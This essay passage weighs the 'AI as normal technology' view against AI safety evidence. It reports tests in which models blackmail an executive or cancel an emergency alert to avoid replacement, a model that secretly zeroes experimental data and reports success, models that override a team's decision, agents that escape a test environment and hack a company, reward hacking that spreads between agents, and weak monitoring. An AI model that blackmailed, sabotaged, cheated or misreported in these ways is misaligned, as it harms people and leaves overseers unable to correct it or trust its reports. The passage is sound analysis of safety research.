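The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a more general reason to expect AI accidents to remain manageable. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they class AI with electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal without escaping human control. They think the right remedies for accidents, arms races, misuse and misalignment depend heavily on whether AI is this kind of technology or something like a person.

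Narayanan and Kapoor's reasoning depends on how slowly people adopt new technology. Laboratories may produce new abilities quickly, but companies and governments have to find uses for them, change how they work and learn what goes wrong. Jotwell, a journal of reviews by legal scholars, describes this as a slow climb up a "ladder of generality" that more computer chips can't speed up. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to trust a system with important jobs only after it has worked well in minor ones, so they would normally find its faults while the damage was still small.

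They conclude that safety work should concentrate on the whole system around a model. According to Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a summary of the essay, they would treat AI safety much like cybersecurity, where people keep finding and fixing particular weaknesses without expecting a final solution. They want governments to reduce uncertainty and make society more resilient, and they warn that drastic measures against superintelligent AI could do more harm than good if AI turns out to be a normal technology. Jotwell's reviewer infers that laws to prevent such a catastrophe would be premature, because legislators would probably aim at the wrong problems.

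The civilian deaths fit this theory well. The die-casting company and Uber each made their systems safer after a single death. War fits it less well, and the essay explicitly excludes military AI. Neither the Russian nor the American military waited for its system to prove itself where mistakes would do little harm. Russia appears to have tested self-targeting drones on a city full of civilians, and American commanders reportedly bypassed warnings about old intelligence before the Minab strike.

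*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a post on LessWrong, grants that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will still be recognisable in 2035, but argues that the question that matters is whether AI might change human life more than any earlier technology. It also objects that Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they regard as the median outcome and give no probabilities, so somebody could accept their whole forecast and still think there was a 10% chance of disaster.

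The post also presents biosecurity as the most concrete catastrophic risk. This risk is a strong reason not to rely on accidents to reveal faults, because a company can repair a fence after one death, but an engineered pandemic could kill millions before anyone learned from it. However, the most likely route to such a pandemic is misuse, so the risk is better evidence that AI is dangerous than that people will lose control of it.

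Another objection is that the essay's predictions about forecasting and persuasion have already failed or soon will. Narayanan and Kapoor deserve credit for making predictions that could fail, and a few wrong ones don't refute their theory. But they offered these predictions as a test of whether AI was behaving like a normal technology, so the failures should count as some evidence against the theory. For example, if AI becomes much better than people at persuading others to act against their own interests, deaths linked to chatbots would look less like ordinary product failures.

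Ordinary safety work also depends on engineers being able to see what went wrong. They could read the Uber car's logs and find the flaw because nothing in the software concealed it. An AI system that hid its actions would make that harder, so researchers have tried to find out whether current models ever do this.

### The executive in the server room

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested 16 models from several developers in simulated companies. Each model acted as an assistant that could read all of the company's emails and send its own without approval. In one scenario, the emails revealed that an executive was having an affair and was about to replace the assistant with another model. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each tried to blackmail him in 96 of 100 runs.

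The researchers then wrote a more extreme scenario in which the model could let Kyle die. He was trapped in a server room with lethal levels of oxygen and heat, and an automatic alert had gone to the emergency services. The model could cancel alerts, but the researchers had told it to cancel only false alarms and warned it that cancelling an alert might affect people's safety. They had also given it the goal of serving American interests, which Kyle and the replacement model did not share. If the model cancelled the alert, Kyle would die and the model would not be replaced.

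| Model | Runs in which it cancelled the alert |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.6 | 93% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 85% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 65% |
| GPT-4.1 | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22% |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0% |

Each figure comes from 100 runs. The researchers excluded any model that cancelled the alert in more than 1% of control runs, which gave it no reason to let Kyle die, because such a model might have misunderstood the situation. The models' written reasoning also makes simple confusion unlikely. In one of its few lethal runs, GPT-4.5 wrote that cancelling the alert was "a clear strategic necessity".

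Anthropic called this scenario "extremely contrived" and did not think anyone would or should set up a model like this. The researchers had deliberately closed off the harmless options in their scenarios, for instance by implying in the emails that arguing with Kyle had already failed. They had also repeatedly revised the blackmail prompts to make two Claude models misbehave more often. Models generally chose ethical ways of reaching a goal when these were available. With no threat of replacement and no conflict over goals, none of the 16 models blackmailed anyone. At the time, Anthropic knew of no such behaviour in real use.

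Whether the models were pursuing an unwanted aim is also debatable, because the researchers had given them a goal. One version of the blackmail tests assigned no goal and told the model that its replacement would have the same priorities. In that version, GPT-4.1's blackmail rate fell from 80% to zero, which suggests that it had been taking an instruction much too far. Claude Opus 4's rate fell only from 96% to 86%. That is better evidence of resistance to replacement, although the researchers could not tell how much of the blackmail came from self-preservation, bad reasoning or suspicion of the setup.

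To check whether the models were treating the scenario as a story, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to state, before acting, whether it was in a test. It blackmailed Kyle in 55.1% of the runs where it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it stated that it was being tested. This makes the results harder to dismiss as play-acting, and means that tests a model can recognise may understate the danger. But the check isn't conclusive, because a model's written reasoning does not always reflect what determines its actions.

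A member of Anthropic's alignment team later told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the point of the blackmail exercise was "to have something to describe to policymakers" (quoted in Willison, 2026). The results are still real, but researchers who look for a vivid example can show only that a behaviour is possible, not how often it would occur in an ordinary office.

### What happened with newer models

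Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in the original test. Anthropic now thinks the behaviour came mainly from the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text, and that later safety training did too little to discourage it. That later training was mostly ordinary chats and included no practice with tools such as email.

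When Anthropic trained a model on correct responses to situations that closely resembled the tests, its rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. The rate fell to 3% when the responses also explained the values behind each choice. A much smaller set of examples, in which the model advised people facing ethical dilemmas, worked equally well.

This is progress, but a perfect score on a published test is limited evidence of how a model will behave in other situations. After training on similar scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone, yet it misbehaved much more often than later models in situations very different from its training. Anthropic acknowledges that its audits cannot yet rule out scenarios in which Claude would choose to take catastrophic action.

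*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for new failures. In one simulation, Gemini 3.1 Pro worked as a research assistant at an AI company and had objected to an experiment that would remove part of another model's ability to report on itself. After the project's leader overruled the objection, Gemini secretly replaced the experiment's key data with zeros and reported a successful run. It admitted this only after the leader asked directly whether anything had changed.

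Over 20 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment 19 times and hid it 11 times. Kimi K2.6 hid an unauthorised action once. The other ten models never hid one in a combined 200 runs, but most of them sometimes blocked or altered the experiment without permission and told the team. Claude Opus 4.6 did this in 13 of its 20 runs. Open disobedience is less worrying than secret sabotage because people can correct it, but the model still overrode them.

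These rates can't be used to rank the models. A model that hid nothing in 20 runs could still have a true rate of around 15%. Lynch and colleagues had also developed the scenario on a few models, especially Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and might have found equally bad behaviour in others if they had looked as hard. In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini mentioned that it might be in a test. None of the four kinds of failure the researchers studied involved killing anyone.

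Some incidents have had real victims. Lynch and colleagues describe an AI agent that published a personal attack on a volunteer software maintainer after he rejected its contribution, to try to make him reverse the decision. In July 2026, OpenAI's test agents left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, according to *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026).

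Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes another security test, run by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). In nine of 43 runs, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the test's intended scope in ways that affected real people and organisations. The testers had deliberately given it internet access, and the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models were off, so the rate in ordinary use should be much lower. Still, by acting outside the task its testers had set, the model came closer to extending its own reach than any machine in the table is known to have done.

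### How often agents cheat

AI agents also misbehave in less dramatic ways, such as reward hacking, which means getting credit for a task without properly doing it. On 1 December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker that includes a test of reward hacking. It gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) ("OpenAI and Anthropic AI agents cheat far less than competitors") gives 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

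Cheating here includes tampering with a scoring system and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives the example of an agent that had to free up space on a shared computer and deleted a large file that another team was still using. The test therefore measures how often an agent pursues a task in ways its operators would not accept, but not whether it would resist shutdown or kill someone.

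Gray Swan nevertheless lists the test under "loss of control", with some reason. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, relays the argument that cheating on small tasks is a bad sign for important ones. InternetUA mentions Anthropic research from August 2026 in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously. But neither source shows how the rate of cheating relates to the risk of catastrophe, and a model that cheats 60 times as often as another is not necessarily 60 times as likely to cause one.

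Low rates can also be misleading. If an agent cheated on 0.8% of a million real tasks, it would cheat 8,000 times. Agents also increasingly work in teams, and *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) found that cheating spreads between them. The study covered 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, and most copied a cheat even when it was labelled "rejected". In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

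Cheating is common. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports it in every one of the institute's capability tests. Most cheating seems to do little damage. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collected 3,607 complaints about misbehaving agents from public posts. Software rated 79% of the complaints negligible or minor and 3.4% severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. Nobody has verified them, and people are more likely to post when an agent deletes their files than when it works as intended.

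### Low risk because of limited abilities

If models sometimes disobey, deceive people and resist replacement in tests, their developers need some other reason to think they won't cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that the risk was low, partly because the company's models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody had noticed.

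Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this argument for METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested.

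The review was fairly light because the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. The review is more credible because Anthropic let its critics publish an unflattering assessment.

Limited ability is an uncomfortable reason for safety because developers are working hard to make AI more capable. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), a second review based on much more access, examined AI that does AI research. It again found that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but also that they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic's own list of limitations includes the possibility that abilities and behaviour will change suddenly as models grow.

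This greatly weakens the argument from the absence of killings. A harmless model and a dangerous one too weak to act would both have killed no one against their operators' wishes, so the absence of such deaths does little to distinguish them. It is even weaker evidence about stronger systems that nobody has built yet.

The absence of known cases would be more reassuring if AI agents had often had the chance to kill someone and never taken it. If an event has not happened in *n* independent opportunities, a standard approximation puts its highest plausible rate at 3/*n*. That limit would be about 3% after 100 real opportunities without a killing, and about 0.03% after 10,000. But nobody knows how many opportunities there have been. Very few agents can cancel an emergency alert, and if one did and someone died, investigators without the agent's logs might blame a software fault.

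It is therefore consistent to consider today's models fairly safe and later ones very dangerous, as Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, does. In September 2026, he personally estimated a more than 10% chance that AI kills all humans within a decade, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that he also considered current risks low and was describing a future without proper safeguards.

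Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objects that many people will take Hubinger's number for an expert estimate, although nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and no field has a record of predicting one. This criticism is fair, because the number isn't based on any measured frequency. The same lack of evidence is also a reason not to be sure that the risk is close to zero. The deaths so far can't be used to estimate the risk, because none is known to have been caused by the kind of system Hubinger fears.
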